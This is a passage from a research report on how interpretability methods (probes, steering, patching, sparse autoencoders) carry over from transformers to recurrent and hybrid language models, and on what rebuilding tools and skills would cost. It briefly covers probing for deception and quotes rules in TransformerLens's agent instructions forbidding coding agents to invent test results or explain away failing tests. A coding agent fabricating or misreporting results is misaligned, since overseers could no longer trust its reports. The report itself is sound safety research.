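and the write is proportional to Δₜ. A large Δₜ therefore clears the memory and stores the current token, while a small one preserves the memory and mostly ignores the token.

*Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) investigated these gates in two Mamba-2 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models read a name, then a long phone book, and had to return that person's number. Because the name came first, they could in theory ignore every other entry, so the size of the state should not matter much. They still did badly on long phone books. Adding the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled the NVIDIA model's accuracy on these.

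The team recorded the gate values for the ten digits of the number in the marked prompt, then patched them into the unmarked one. Accuracy rose almost to the level of the marked prompt, and patching in the other direction removed the advantage. Multiplying the gates for those digits by a constant could make accuracy nearly perfect or nearly zero. This shows that the gates control what the model retains, but it is not a practical repair because the researchers have to know where the answer is.

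Probes suggested why the gates fail. Without the marker, a probe on the token's representation couldn't reliably tell whether the token belonged to the right entry until nearly ten layers in. The gates reflected this only several layers later, after some of the layers that needed to store the number had already run. Yarden and colleagues also trained probes on the flattened recurrent state, replacing the phone numbers with one of 20 professions so that a simple classifier would work.

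Deleting components is easier than patching gates, but the results can be hard to interpret. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) used hooks to skip all layers of one kind at a time in Qwen3.5-0.8B. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose from 7.6 in the intact model to 625 without the six softmax layers and 268,337 without the 18 Gated DeltaNet layers.

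The second deletion removed three times as many layers, so the team also removed random layers for comparison. Removing six at random gave an average perplexity of 41,154 over five trials, but one trial that included the first layer scored 204,370, while the other four averaged 350. The overall average was far worse than the result of removing the softmax layers, but in those four trials random removal did less damage. The average therefore reflects the importance of the first layer more than that of attention, and Borobia and colleagues advise caution because the results varied so widely.

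They also ran the test on Falcon-H1-0.5B, which has attention and Mamba-2 side by side in each layer. In Falcon they could switch off one path and keep the layer's MLP, but skipping a layer in Qwen also removes its MLP. They warn that the effect sizes in the two models are therefore not comparable, although the hooks worked in both.

### Diffusion and looped models

There is less evidence on models further from the standard transformer. Diffusion language models often still use transformer layers, but they fill in many positions at once. Barez and colleagues explain that this undermines a basic assumption of many methods, that the next token shows what the model is about to do. In a standard model, a researcher can test a patch by comparing the scores of "yes" and "no" as the next word. In a diffusion model, the researcher must also choose a denoising step and a position, and later steps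 may hide the effect or spread it to other words. In the DLM-Scope experiments, SAEs and feature steering worked on Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, but the survey concludes that mechanistic understanding of these models is still lacking.

Barez and colleagues do not cover looped or latent-reasoning models in their discussion of methods beyond transformers. Most methods for the residual stream should at least run on a looped model, because it passes vectors through ordinary layers. A hook on such a layer will run once per loop, so a researcher has to record which pass each activation came from. A tuned lens might need a separate map for every pass, and a steering vector calculated on the first pass might not work on the fifth. These predictions are based on how the models work and need testing. Latent reasoning also removes the written steps that researchers normally use to label activations, so training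 examples for a probe could be harder to find.

### What carried over and what did not

| | Methods | Where they have been tested |
|---|---|---|
| Carried over almost unchanged | Steering vectors, the tuned lens and linear probes on the residual stream | Mamba and RWKV (Paulo and colleagues); probes also in hybrids (Kale and colleagues) |
| | Patching the residual stream or a layer's output | Mamba, Nemotron-H, Qwen3.5, Granite and others |
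| | SAEs on the residual stream | Qwen3.5, in Qwen-Scope, though with little published evaluation |
| Needed a new object to act on | Steering, probing or patching the recurrent state | RWKV and Mamba; Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-H |
| | Patching gates and short convolutions | Mamba and Mamba-2 |
| | Dictionaries for what a layer writes to its state | Small Qwen3.5 and Mamba-2 models, in WriteSAE |
| No tested counterpart yet | Scores for how one head's output feeds another, calculated from weights alone | None |
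| | Tracing SAE features from token to token with attention patterns held fixed | None |

The methods in the first group work on a vector at one token position, and a recurrent layer adds its result to that vector just as an attention layer does. Methods in the middle group study how information moves between positions, which is where the architectures differ. The experimental logic still applied, but researchers had to write new hooks, use slower code, or work out which layers to patch jointly.

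The methods in the last group depend on simple, fixed relations between positions or between weight matrices. Researchers might still find replacements, such as holding a recurrent layer's gates, keys and queries fixed. Barez and colleagues list how to trace causal effects across state updates as an open question for these models. Attention grids fall between the last two groups because Mamba-2 has an exact equivalent, while the equivalent for Gated DeltaNet has to include every later erasure.

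Simple fact editing also seems to carry over. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso cite earlier work that used ROME, a method for changing a single fact in a transformer's weights, to find and edit facts in Mamba.

### How much of this concerns safety

Five of the seven experimental studies in this section are about retrieving a name, word or number from the prompt. Another, by Borobia and colleagues, uses general benchmarks and perplexity. Only Paulo and colleagues tested behaviours chosen for their relevance to alignment, and only their Alice-and-Bob experiment resembles detecting deception. That 2024 experiment used two models of about 3 billion parameters, neither a hybrid.

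The retrieval studies are still useful to safety researchers, because a model that follows an instruction from early in a long document has to retrieve it first. In simple tasks, researchers also know the right answer and can build matched prompts, which they can rarely do for deception. But nobody has shown that a method that finds one word in a list of eight pairs can also find an intention that develops over thousands of tokens.

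Running the Alice-and-Bob test on a hybrid model would require no new method. The probes work on the residual stream, Qwen3.5 has public weights, and the original experiment used existing datasets and only lightly modified code. Researchers could also probe the recurrent state to see whether it ever holds the correct answer when the residual stream does not.

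## How much of researchers' expertise is specific to transformers?

When researchers tried probes, steering vectors and patching on recurrent and hybrid models, they kept most of the methods but had to work out again where to apply them and how to interpret the results. Those judgements depend on experience, which most interpretability researchers gained on transformers. Part of that experience is general skill in designing experiments, which applies to any network. The rest is expectations about how information moves through a model, and several of these are less reliable when the model has a recurrent state.

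### Five working assumptions

Researchers often call these expectations intuition, but most of them are specific enough to write down:

- an attention pattern shows where a head gets its information;
- the attention head is the natural unit of analysis;
- earlier tokens stay available, unchanged, to every later token;
- layers communicate only through the residual stream;
- concepts correspond to directions in activation space.

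Only the assumption about earlier tokens fails outright in a recurrent layer. The others need qualifications, some of which also apply to transformers.

Anthropic researchers described much of this in 2021, in a mathematical framework for reverse-engineering transformers. In the accompanying exercises, on the Transformer Circuits site, readers write the weights of individual attention heads by hand so that the heads carry out an algorithm.

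Attention patterns are informative because a softmax head outputs a weighted average of values. If 95 per cent of the weight falls on one token, most of the output usually comes from that token's value. But that value may contain information from other tokens. In induction, the later head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. It can find that position only because an earlier layer has copied the word there, which the later head's pattern doesn't show. Barez and colleagues trace the wider dispute over whether attention explains a model's behaviour to 2019, well before hybrids became common.

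Unlike standard attention weights, the weights calculated for a linear-attention layer are not shares of a total. A short convolution also mixes each token with the few before it, so a large weight on one token may reflect its neighbour. The pattern of weights is still a rough guide, provided the calculation includes every erasure from the layer's memory.

The attention head is a convenient unit because the heads in a layer work separately and the layer adds up their results:

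layer output = Σₕ Wₕoₕ

Here oₕ is the output of head h, and Wₕ is the part of the output matrix that multiplies it. Gated DeltaNet keeps this structure, with a separate state for each head. In Mamba-2, a normalisation that usually spans many heads comes before the output matrix, so removing one head rescales the others. The original Mamba has no heads, and each channel has its own small state. The useful unit can also be larger than a layer. For example, Zeng and colleagues had to copy three recurrent layers together in Qwen3.5-9B.

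Earlier tokens stay available in a transformer because no position can alter the activations before it, and the KV cache keeps a separate entry for each token. A recurrent model's earlier activations don't change either, but later tokens can use only what remains of them in the state. Ignoring any erasure, an entry in a head's state that fades by 1 per cent per token keeps about 0.7 per cent of its strength after 500 tokens, while one that fades by 0.1 per cent per token keeps about 61 per cent.

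A researcher therefore has to check whether the information is still available when the model has to use it. The same check applies to some transformers, because layers with sliding-window attention read only a fixed number of recent tokens.

At any one position, layers still communicate only through the residual stream, since the recurrent state, like the KV cache, carries information from one token to the next within a layer. But an intervention can affect more of what a layer has stored. Suppose a researcher patches the stream at token 50. In a transformer, the next attention layer stores a different key and value for token 50 and leaves its entries for tokens 1 to 49 unchanged. In a Gated DeltaNet layer, the patch can also change the fading factor, the write strength and the direction of the erasure. The layer may then lose part of what it held about token 20, and the researcher could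 wrongly attribute the result to information about token 50.

The idea that concepts are directions is the least specific to transformers. Barez and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis, and their history of the field goes back to Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 work on concepts spread across many units. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to follow the hidden state of a recurrent network as it processed a sentence. The steering and probing results on Mamba and RWKV support the same idea for the residual stream of newer recurrent models. The right units inside a matrix-shaped state are less clear, as the mixed results of WriteSAE suggest.

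### When deleting a component misleads

Researchers often test a component by deleting it and seeing whether the model gets worse. In the word-pair experiment, this test missed the recurrent layers whose transplanted output redirected Qwen3.5-9B's answer. Deletion shows whether the model can work without a component but not whether the component's output can determine the answer, which a transplant tests.

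A model can still answer correctly after losing a component that normally decides its answer. Suppose a component adds 5 to the score of the word it selects, and a backup adds 4 to the correct word only when the first component's output is missing. If researchers delete the first component, the correct word still scores 4, which is enough for the model to choose it. If they instead replace the first component's output with one that selects a different word, that word scores 5, the backup stays inactive, and the model gives the wrong answer.

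Transformers also have backup components. *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in interpretability, describes attention heads whose contributions change substantially to compensate when another head is deleted. Researchers who have seen this in GPT-2 already know not to rely on deletion alone to tell what a component does, and the lesson applies directly to hybrids.

In a hybrid model, the deletion test can mislead a researcher who already believes that the softmax attention layers do all the retrieval. That researcher expects that deleting recurrent layers won't affect retrieval. If retrieval is unaffected, the result seems to confirm the belief, so the researcher has little reason to run a second test.

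### What newcomers learn

New researchers learn about transformers from the start. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a four-to-five-week bootcamp in London whose alumni work at organisations including Apollo Research, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute. Its interpretability week covers building GPT-2, TransformerLens, induction heads, indirect object identification, steering vectors and linear probes. An optional first week introduces convolutional networks and two kinds of generative model, but no recurrent or hybrid language model appears in the published syllabus.

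The transformer material is also the largest part of ARENA's curriculum. Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (2026) counts 12 exercise sets on transformer interpretability, twice as many as on the fundamentals of deep learning. When ARENA added eight sets on alignment science and interpretability, it recommended "Transformers from Scratch" as preparation for all of them.

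Other introductory resources also focus on transformers. TransformerLens directs newcomers to the ARENA tutorials, which teach them to use TransformerLens. TARA, a 14-week part-time programme in the Asia-Pacific region, covers selected parts of ARENA's curriculum. Northeastern University's *Week 1*, the opening of a course on interpretability, starts with the intermediate layers of a transformer and the logit lens. Some material covers other architectures, but newcomers have to look for it. For example, *Useful starting code for interpretability* lists one notebook on Mamba among several on transformers.

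MATS is a research fellowship that some ARENA alumni later join. Fellows do research with a mentor, so the architectures they learn about depend largely on the mentor's projects.

GPT-2 is a sensible model to teach with because it runs in a free online notebook and researchers have already worked out some of its circuits, so students can compare their answers with published ones. One of ARENA's suggested final projects is to apply the indirect object identification method to other circuits. Students could do this in a model other than GPT-2, since Ensign and Garriga-Alonso have already shown how to adapt the method to Mamba.

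ARENA's organisers also revise the course often. They write in their report on the eighth run that AI safety techniques can become obsolete within months, and they added material on activation oracles, attribution graphs and AI control for that run. In ARENA's summary of feedback, participants most often asked for agentic coding workflows, red teaming, scalable oversight and more on AI control. The summary mentions no requests for other architectures, so low demand may explain the gap better than any difficulty in writing new exercises.

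In the same report, participants in June 2026 estimated that learning the interpretability week's content on their own would have taken them 2.4 weeks on average. ARENA gives the previous run's estimate as 3.2 weeks. These are guesses by people who had just taken the course, and some of them reported that they and others had got through only about half of that week's material. Still, the estimates suggest that a newcomer can learn the basics of transformer interpretability in weeks. A researcher who already knows those basics should need less time to learn how a recurrent layer differs, since much of the week covers general methods such as probing.

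The estimates provide little information about informal knowledge, such as how to recognise an odd result or choose which component to test first. Nobody seems to have measured how long interpretability researchers take to acquire this knowledge, or how much of it they lose when they switch architectures.

### What happens when scientists change direction

Economists have measured larger changes of research direction. Hill and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, studied about 26 million papers and 1.7 million patents. For papers, they compared the journals a new paper cites with those the author cited before:

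pivot size = 1 − cos(r_new, r_old)

Each r lists how often the work cites each journal. The pivot size is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions, and 1 if the two lists have no journal in common. If a scientist used to cite journals A and B equally and now cites A and C equally, the pivot size is 0.5.

Hill and colleagues found that about 7.4 per cent of papers with the smallest pivots were among the 5 per cent most cited in their field and year, compared with 2.2 per cent of those with the largest. Scientists whose work is already going badly might be more likely to change topics, which would exaggerate the penalty. But Hill and colleagues also found a penalty when outside events, including the COVID-19 pandemic, pushed or drew scientists into new areas.

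A change of model architecture would count as a very small pivot on this scale. A paper on circuits in Mamba cites much of the same interpretability research as a paper on circuits in GPT-2, and the two kinds of paper often appear at the same conferences. If the penalty applies at all, the relevant comparison is between very small pivots and slightly larger ones. Citations are also an imperfect measure of how much a change of architecture would set back a safety group. A good paper in a new area may get fewer citations because its authors are unknown there, but an interpretability researcher who moves to hybrid models keeps most of the same readers.

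Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, measured what it takes to get scientists to change research topics. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sometimes invites applications on a specific topic and sets money aside for them. Myers used data on these calls to estimate how a scientist's chance of applying depends on the money available and the topic's similarity to their earlier work. The model also accounts for competition, since a scientist may not apply if many others are likely to.

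Similarity mattered much more than money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. According to the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), it took four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year, to get a scientist to change direction by one standard deviation, which Myers considered a small difference in substance. Those figures imply initial funding of about $330,000 a year.

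The $1 million figure shouldn't be used as the price of moving an interpretability researcher to hybrids, because Myers's scale covers the range of topics in biomedical research. On a similar scale for computer science, almost any interpretability researcher would be among the closest matches for a call on hybrid models. The results therefore suggest that such a call would attract people who already study transformers and struggle to attract people from unrelated fields. They don't show how people already in interpretability would respond.

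The price also includes preferences. Let B again be the extra value of working on the new topic and C the switching cost. A payment P persuades a scientist to move when

P > C − B

A scientist who finds the new topic much less interesting has a negative B and will ask for a large payment even if the topic is easy to learn. Myers's estimates can't distinguish this lack of interest from difficulty learning the topic, so they don't measure lock-in directly. Myers also found that the higher productivity of the scientists who pursue these grants may more than offset the extra cost of targeted research.

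For a group moving from transformers to hybrids, both studies are therefore better evidence about the direction of the effect than about its size. Scientists tend to do less successful work, and need more persuading, as they move further from what they know. But a change of architecture is a small move by either study's measure, and neither study shows how large the effect is for a move that small.

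### Skills and findings that carry over

Much of the skill this research requires has little to do with attention. A researcher who can build matched prompts, choose a control that could prove the hypothesis wrong and tell a real effect from noise can use those skills on any model. Linear algebra also transfers, and it is more useful for studying the recurrent state because that state is a sum of products of vectors.

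*Interpretability*, a university lecture (Minneker, 2026), lists five learning objectives, only one of which is about tracing circuits in small transformers. The others include skills that don't require softmax attention: using the logit lens and sparse autoencoders, distinguishing probing evidence from patching evidence, and judging when behavioural tests are enough.

Some of the methods are also older than the transformer. Barez and colleagues describe studies from 2015 and 2016 in which researchers inspected individual neurons in recurrent networks and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. In the 1990s, other researchers extracted finite state automata from recurrent networks. These are simplified descriptions that list a network's possible states and show how each input moves it from one to another. This method probably would not scale to the much larger state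 of a modern layer. But researchers who remember the early work on recurrent networks may have experience that is useful for interpreting newer recurrent models and that ARENA's syllabus doesn't cover.

Some transformer specialists have already moved to other architectures. Adrià Garriga-Alonso worked on automated circuit discovery in transformers before studying Mamba, and Nora Belrose worked on the tuned lens before testing it on recurrent models. Their transformer experience didn't prevent them from doing useful work on these models. Both chose to switch, though, so others might find it harder.

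Researchers also know about particular mechanisms, and they need a way to judge whether a mechanism found in one model is likely to exist in another. A framework published in 2025 distinguishes five ways two mechanisms might match: they might do the same job, appear at a similar point in training, occupy a similar position in the model, interact with other components in a similar way, or correspond to a similar region of the model's weights.

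To test the idea, the framework's author tracked attention heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia, a family of transformers, using models of 14 to 410 million parameters trained from different random seeds. The heads developed very similarly across models, appearing earlier and becoming stronger in larger ones, but their positions were less consistent. So even within one family of transformers, knowing which layer a head occupies in one model gives only limited help in finding its counterpart in another.

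Researchers can ask the same five questions about Mamba, whose short convolution also brings in information from the previous token. The table compares the convolution with a previous-token head, using the Mamba experiments by Arora and colleagues and by Ensign and Garriga-Alonso.

| Way of corresponding | Previous-token head and Mamba's convolution |
|---|---|
| Same job | Yes, in associative recall: both connect a key to the value that follows it |
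| Similar point in training | Not tested in these experiments |
| Similar position | Apparently not: in GPT-2 Small's circuit for indirect object identification the heads are in early layers, while in mamba-370m the key layer is number 39 of 48 |
| Similar interactions | Partly: both prepare a later lookup, but Mamba can do the lookup in the same layer |
| Similar region of the weights | No obvious equivalent: a head learns where to look through its query and key matrices, while a convolution has a fixed reach |

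A researcher who knows about previous-token heads would therefore be right to look for something in Mamba that does the same job. They would be wrong to look for an early layer that feeds a later one on the original recall task, but right to do so in a Mamba trained without its convolution on the harder version.

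## What would rebuilding for a new architecture cost?

A group that moves to a new architecture pays for software, for new sparse autoencoders (SAEs) if it uses them, and for the months in which its researchers get less done. The public evidence on software costs consists of a funding request and a release history. The cost of SAEs can be estimated with arithmetic that anyone can redo, but there is almost no public evidence on how much the lost productivity costs.

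Each figure here is reported by a named source, calculated from other figures, or assumed, meaning that it is a guess needed to complete a calculation. Two assumed prices recur: $2.50 an hour to rent a data-centre GPU, and $15,000 a month to employ a researcher or engineer, including overheads.

### Software: the TransformerBridge record

The best public record of rebuilding costs is for TransformerBridge, the TransformerLens system that puts hooks around Hugging Face's own model code. In 2025 its designer, Bryce Meyer, asked for money on Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects.

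| Item | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Two months of Meyer's work | $10,000 | Reported |
| The same two months for Fabian, a contributor whom Meyer mentored | $3,000 | Reported |
| Full goal, to keep Meyer on the library for the rest of 2025 | $30,000 | Reported |
| Time from design to the release of version 3.0 | More than a year | Reported |
| A year of Meyer's work at the requested rate | $60,000 | Calculated |
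| A year of an engineer's work at $15,000 a month | $180,000 | Calculated from an assumed price |

The $13,000 from Neel Nanda covered only two months of work on the system. Meyer already had a proof of concept and promised a beta version by the end of that period. Meyer later wrote that full-time development had funding until the end of the year. At that point the beta covered about 90 per cent of what people did with the old version and could in theory load almost 5,000 models, compared with 200 before. The finished release came out in April 2026.

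Larson had taken over as project lead in February 2026 because Meyer needed to step back. Larson had worked with Meyer in an earlier job, had followed the project since the summer, and had contributed since the autumn. Few small libraries have a successor who already knows the code, and a library without one could lose months. The table leaves out that risk and the work of volunteers. The true cost of TransformerBridge was probably at least $60,000 and may have been well above $180,000 at commercial rates.

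The public grant behind NDIF, the service that runs nnsight experiments on remote hardware, is much larger. The US National Science Foundation announced $9 million in 2024 (reported) for the project, which Northeastern University leads. NDIF would have needed most of that money even if every language model were a transformer, because large models need many GPUs whatever their architecture. The grant therefore shows the cost of shared access to large models but is little help in estimating the cost of changing architecture.

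### One more adapter or a new kind of component

The cost of supporting new models in a library like TransformerLens has roughly this form:

software cost = F + n·a + m·c

Rebuilding for a new architecture involves building a framework, writing each new adapter, and adding support for each new kind of component. TransformerBridge already provides the framework, and it was designed to make each adapter easy to write.

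Writing an adapter takes little work when the library already has a component for each part of the new model. TransformerLens' *Contributing* describes the work as "mostly bookkeeping". The developer reads Hugging Face's code for the model, copies the most similar existing adapter, matches the module names and converts any weights with a different layout. Then the developer registers the adapter and compares its output with the original model's. Forgetting to register the adapter is the most common silent failure, according to TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Creation Guide*. Registration is easy to get wrong because the guide lists three files to change, the *Contributing* page two, and the repository's instructions for coding agents four.

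Some adapters take almost no work to write. TransformerLens added support for the mixture-of-experts version of Qwen3.5 by combining the Gated DeltaNet component from one adapter with the expert layers from another, according to the commit log in a September 2026 copy of its repository. For FalconMamba, the developers reused the whole Mamba adapter and added one normalisation step inside the layer. Leaving out that step raised the mismatch with the original model from about 0.0000002 to more than 0.001.

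No source gives the time it takes to write an adapter. An experienced developer would plausibly need two to five working days (assumed), which comes to about $1,400 to $3,600 (calculated). The cost recurs because any minor release of Hugging Face's library can rearrange the modules an adapter points to. A group with an unpublished architecture can write its own adapter and load it from a separate package, as TransformerLens' *External Architecture Adapter Registration* explains, but then has to do this maintenance itself.

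A new kind of component takes more work. TransformerLens accepts one only when its computation is fundamentally different from any existing component's, and requires tests of the computation and of any state it carries from token to token. The guide's table of adapters to copy from covers ordinary transformers, mixtures of experts, encoder-decoder models and models that accept images, but no recurrent or hybrid models. A developer adding a new recurrent layer has to work out where the hooks should go, and may need to change other code. When the developers added Bamba, IBM's hybrid, text generation crashed because the library's generation loop treated every recurrent model as if it passed its state the way Mamba-1 does. Their fix also corrected generation for Nemotron-H.

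Work to extend the general verification suite to state space models was also unfinished. A comment in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/model_bridge/architecture_adapter.py* (2026) refers to a plan for "the full refactor", but the plan was in a file on a developer's computer, so outsiders can't tell how much work it involved.

A new component seems likely to take an engineer one to three months, at a cost of $15,000 to $45,000. Like the range for an adapter, this is an assumption, but it is less certain because the work depends on how unusual the layer is.

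### Training SAEs for a model like Qwen3.5-9B

*Qwen-Scope* reports that Qwen3.5-9B has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, and that its SAEs have 65,536 dictionary entries. Training one SAE per layer at these dimensions would mean training 32 SAEs, each with about 0.54 billion weights.

Training a dense network takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight for each token, two to compute the output and four to compute the gradients. With an assumed one billion tokens, the 32 SAEs therefore need

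6 × 0.537 billion × 1 billion × 32 ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP

The language model also has to process the text to produce the activations. That takes about two operations per weight for each token, or 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total for 9 billion weights. If a GPU sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is an assumption, it would finish both jobs in about 84 hours.

| | 1 billion tokens | 8 billion tokens | Basis |
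|---|---|---|---|
| SAE training | 1.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 8.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | Calculated |
| Forward passes of the model | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP | Calculated |
| GPU time | 84 hours | 673 hours | Calculated from an assumed speed |
| GPU rent | $210 | $1,680 | Calculated from assumed speed and price |
| Storage for all activations, at two bytes per number | 262 TB | 2.1 PB | Calculated |

These estimates are much lower than the reputation of SAE suites might suggest. They include operations for every weight, although an SAE of the kind Qwen used keeps only 50 or 100 dictionary entries per token. Code that skipped the inactive entries would need as little as a sixth of the training operations. But the estimates leave out failed runs, tuning and evaluation. If we assume these would raise the total tenfold, the 8-billion-token suite would cost about $17,000.

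Storage would cost more than computation if the group kept the activations. At an assumed $20 per terabyte a month, storing 262 TB costs about $5,200 a month, while producing the same activations again takes about 12.5 GPU-hours, or $31. The group could instead train on activations as the model produces them and then discard them. Training all 32 SAEs at once would take about 275 GB of memory, at an assumed 16 bytes per weight, but a GPU with 80 GB could train four at a time beside the language model. The group would then have to run the text through the model eight times, raising the total to about 172 GPU-hours, or $430. Storing activations makes sense for an organisation that trains many different SAEs on the same activations.

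The features also need labels. A common method is to collect texts that activate a feature and have a stronger language model summarise what they share. The 32 dictionaries have about 2.1 million entries. Assuming 2,000 tokens of examples per entry and a price of $0.50 per million tokens, labelling them all would cost about $2,100, ten times the hardware rent for training the dictionaries on one billion tokens. A group could save most of this by labelling only the features it comes across.

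### Comparison with Gemma Scope

Google DeepMind's paper on the first Gemma Scope suite reports training SAEs on 4 to 16 billion tokens, with 8 billion for most widths. The work used more than 20 per cent as much computation as training GPT-3, and about 20 pebibytes of stored activations. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, so the suite took at least 6.3 × 10²² (calculated). That is about 65 times the computation in the 8-billion-token example, with about 11 times the storage. At the speed and price assumed above, this much computation would take about 44,000 GPU-hours and cost $109,000. This is not what DeepMind paid, because it used its own chips.

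Gemma Scope was larger because it covered more models, sites and dictionary sizes, at several levels of sparsity. DeepMind reported about 110 petabytes of stored data and more than a trillion trained weights for Gemma Scope 2. The 32 SAEs in the example have 17 billion weights.

The Qwen team's suite lies between these extremes. Its 14 groups of SAEs have about 253 billion weights in total (calculated from the reported sizes). Training them on one billion tokens each would take roughly 1,060 GPU-hours, not counting the forward passes.

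A safety group rarely needs a suite of SAEs on DeepMind's scale. Even a small non-profit can afford the computation for one set on the residual stream. The estimated cost doesn't depend on the type of layer, so SAEs for a transformer of the same shape would cost the same. If the developer has already published SAEs, as Qwen has for Qwen3.5-9B, the group only has to download them. One set takes up about 34 GB at two bytes per weight.

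### Dictionaries for the recurrent state

The bill grows when a group wants to decompose what a hybrid remembers. Qwen3.5-0.8B, the smallest model in its family, has 18 linear-attention layers with 16 heads each. One dictionary for each head in each layer makes 288. With 16,384 numbers in every head's state, the states after a single token hold

18 × 16 × 16,384 ≈ 4.7 million numbers

| | Residual stream, Qwen3.5-9B | Recurrent states, Qwen3.5-0.8B | Recurrent states, Qwen3.5-9B |
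|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionaries | 32 | 288 | 768 |
| Numbers per token | 131,072 | 4.7 million | 12.6 million |
| Storage for 1 billion tokens | 262 TB | 9.4 PB | 25 PB |

*All figures are calculated. The last column assumes 32 state heads per layer, the number in Qwen3.5-4B.*

For each token, the smallest model's states thus hold 36 times as many numbers as the residual stream across all layers of a model more than ten times its size. A group could reduce the storage by saving only each token's key, value and two gate values, then rebuilding the state during training. This would cut the numbers stored per head from 16,384 to 258, and the total storage from 9.4 PB to about 150 TB. The group could also use far less text. WriteSAE, the dictionary of matrices shaped like a layer's writes, used only about 5 million tokens. Storing the full states of all 288 heads for that many tokens would take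 48 TB.

Young reports about 180 hours on an H100 GPU for the whole WriteSAE project, and about six for one standard configuration. If those six hours covered a single head, 288 heads would take 1,728 hours, or about $4,300. If they covered all 48 heads in the three layers Young studied, 288 heads would take only 36 hours. The lower figure is probably closer, because Young also describes a comparison of 720 training runs, which would have averaged 15 minutes or less if the 180 hours include them.

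So state dictionaries are hard to build because nobody has a recipe that works reliably, not because of the computation. Young's recipe failed on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and on two other architectures, RWKV-7 and DeltaNet. Learned entries beat deletion at 45.3 per cent of positions in RWKV-7 and 48.3 per cent in DeltaNet, about what chance would give. Young attributes the DeltaNet result to the lack of fading. DeltaNet's state accumulates every earlier write, so the dictionary learns their average direction and reproduces no single write well.

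Each kind of layer may also need its own kind of dictionary entry. For RWKV-7, Young used a sum of two products of vectors instead of the single product that worked for Gated DeltaNet. Building a state dictionary for a new recurrent layer is therefore a research project, and a group may spend six months (an assumed figure) on it without producing anything usable.

### Months of reduced output

If N researchers take T months to adjust, and work at a fraction r of their usual output in that time, the group loses

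N × T × (1 − r) person-months

Four researchers who work at 75 per cent capacity for three months lose three person-months of work, worth $45,000 at the assumed salary. That money would pay for enough rented GPU time to train the 8-billion-token suite about 27 times.

Every input to this example is a guess, because nobody has measured T or r for interpretability researchers who change architecture. The ARENA participants' estimate of 2.4 weeks is for newcomers, and the pivot penalty is for much larger moves. An experienced researcher might need two weeks to learn how Gated DeltaNet works and then lose more time to small mistakes, such as misreading a hook with a familiar name. Half a month to a month of lost work per person seems reasonable for a hybrid, but a quarter of a month would also fit the evidence, and so would two months.

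Even if the loss were a tenth of the estimate, or $4,500 for the whole group, people would still cost more than GPUs, which rent for $1,680 in the larger of the two SAE examples. This conclusion would not hold for a group that wanted to match Gemma Scope.

### Do coding agents change the account?

AI tools have already changed the work of writing adapters. When TransformerLens 3.0 came out, Larson was working on a tool in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, would draft an adapter from an architecture's Hugging Face name. Larson hoped eventually to automate the whole job. TransformerLens' instructions for coding agents, *AGENTS.md*, now include the command `/add-model-support` for adding a model.

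The commit log lists Claude Fable 5, a 2026 Anthropic model, as co-author of more than 20 adapters in one batch of changes. Version 3.0 had launched with 48 architectures after more than a year of work. That work also included building the framework, so the comparison is uneven, but it suggests that an adapter now takes much less human time.

Larson's announcement confirms the plan. The code that TransformerLens published on its website in April 2026 refers to a Claude plan file, so the developers were using Claude by then. The credits to Fable 5 and the instructions for agents come from a mirror of the repository on the code-hosting site GitCode. A mirror normally copies commit messages unchanged, so there is little reason to doubt the credits. But a co-author credit doesn't show how much of the code the model wrote, or how long a person spent checking it.

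At least three of the new adapters are for architectures with recurrent layers: Qwen3.5's mixture-of-experts version, FalconMamba and Bamba. All three use components that the library already had, so they are good evidence that agents reduce a, the cost of an adapter, but weaker evidence that agents reduce c, the cost of a new component. Agents may well be able to write new components too. The developers and the model also repaired shared code in this batch, including the generation loop that crashed on Bamba.

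They also found an older bug that could have affected experiments. Dropout sets random activations to zero during training and should be off afterwards. TransformerLens's wrappers had been stuck in training mode, so any model with dropout in its settings could give different activations each time it ran on the same prompt. They noticed the bug only because a small test version of ByteDance's Seed-OSS had dropout switched on.

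Even with agents, adapters still have to be checked. TransformerLens verified many of these adapters on tiny models, some with random weights, and left the full-sized ones for later because they need more hardware. By default, verification stores each weight in four bytes, so one copy of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's weights takes about 140 GB (calculated). Tests on a tiny model can miss faults that appear in the real one, as happened with Arcee's Trinity models.

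Scores also need interpretation. The adapter for M2M100, a translation model from Meta, scored only 38.6 out of 100 for text quality, even though its output matched the original model's token for token. The test had not specified a language to translate into. A person or an agent had to investigate to find out whether the adapter was at fault.

The instructions in *AGENTS.md* forbid agents to invent test results, to dismiss a failing test as an old problem, or to blame a numerical difference on rounding without evidence. Much of the work of adding models to Hugging Face's library now involves coding agents. Hugging Face's *mlinter*, which introduces a program for checking model code, describes how an agent can write code that runs correctly but breaks conventions in ways an experienced reviewer would notice within seconds.

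Agents do little to reduce the other two entries directly. They can write SAE training code and monitor the runs, but the GPU bill stays the same. They could help a researcher adjust faster by explaining an unfamiliar layer or building a test for a suspicious result. That effect has not been measured either, and it could be large.

### Three scenarios

The table applies these figures to a group of four researchers that pays for everything itself. Totals in dollars use the assumed salary.

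| | New hybrid made of known layers | Purely recurrent model with a new kind of layer | System without a residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.1 to 0.25 person-months | 1 to 3 person-months | 12 to 24 person-months |
| SAEs or other dictionaries | 84 to 673 GPU-hours | The same for the residual stream, plus 6 person-months of research on the state | 12 person-months of research on what to decompose |
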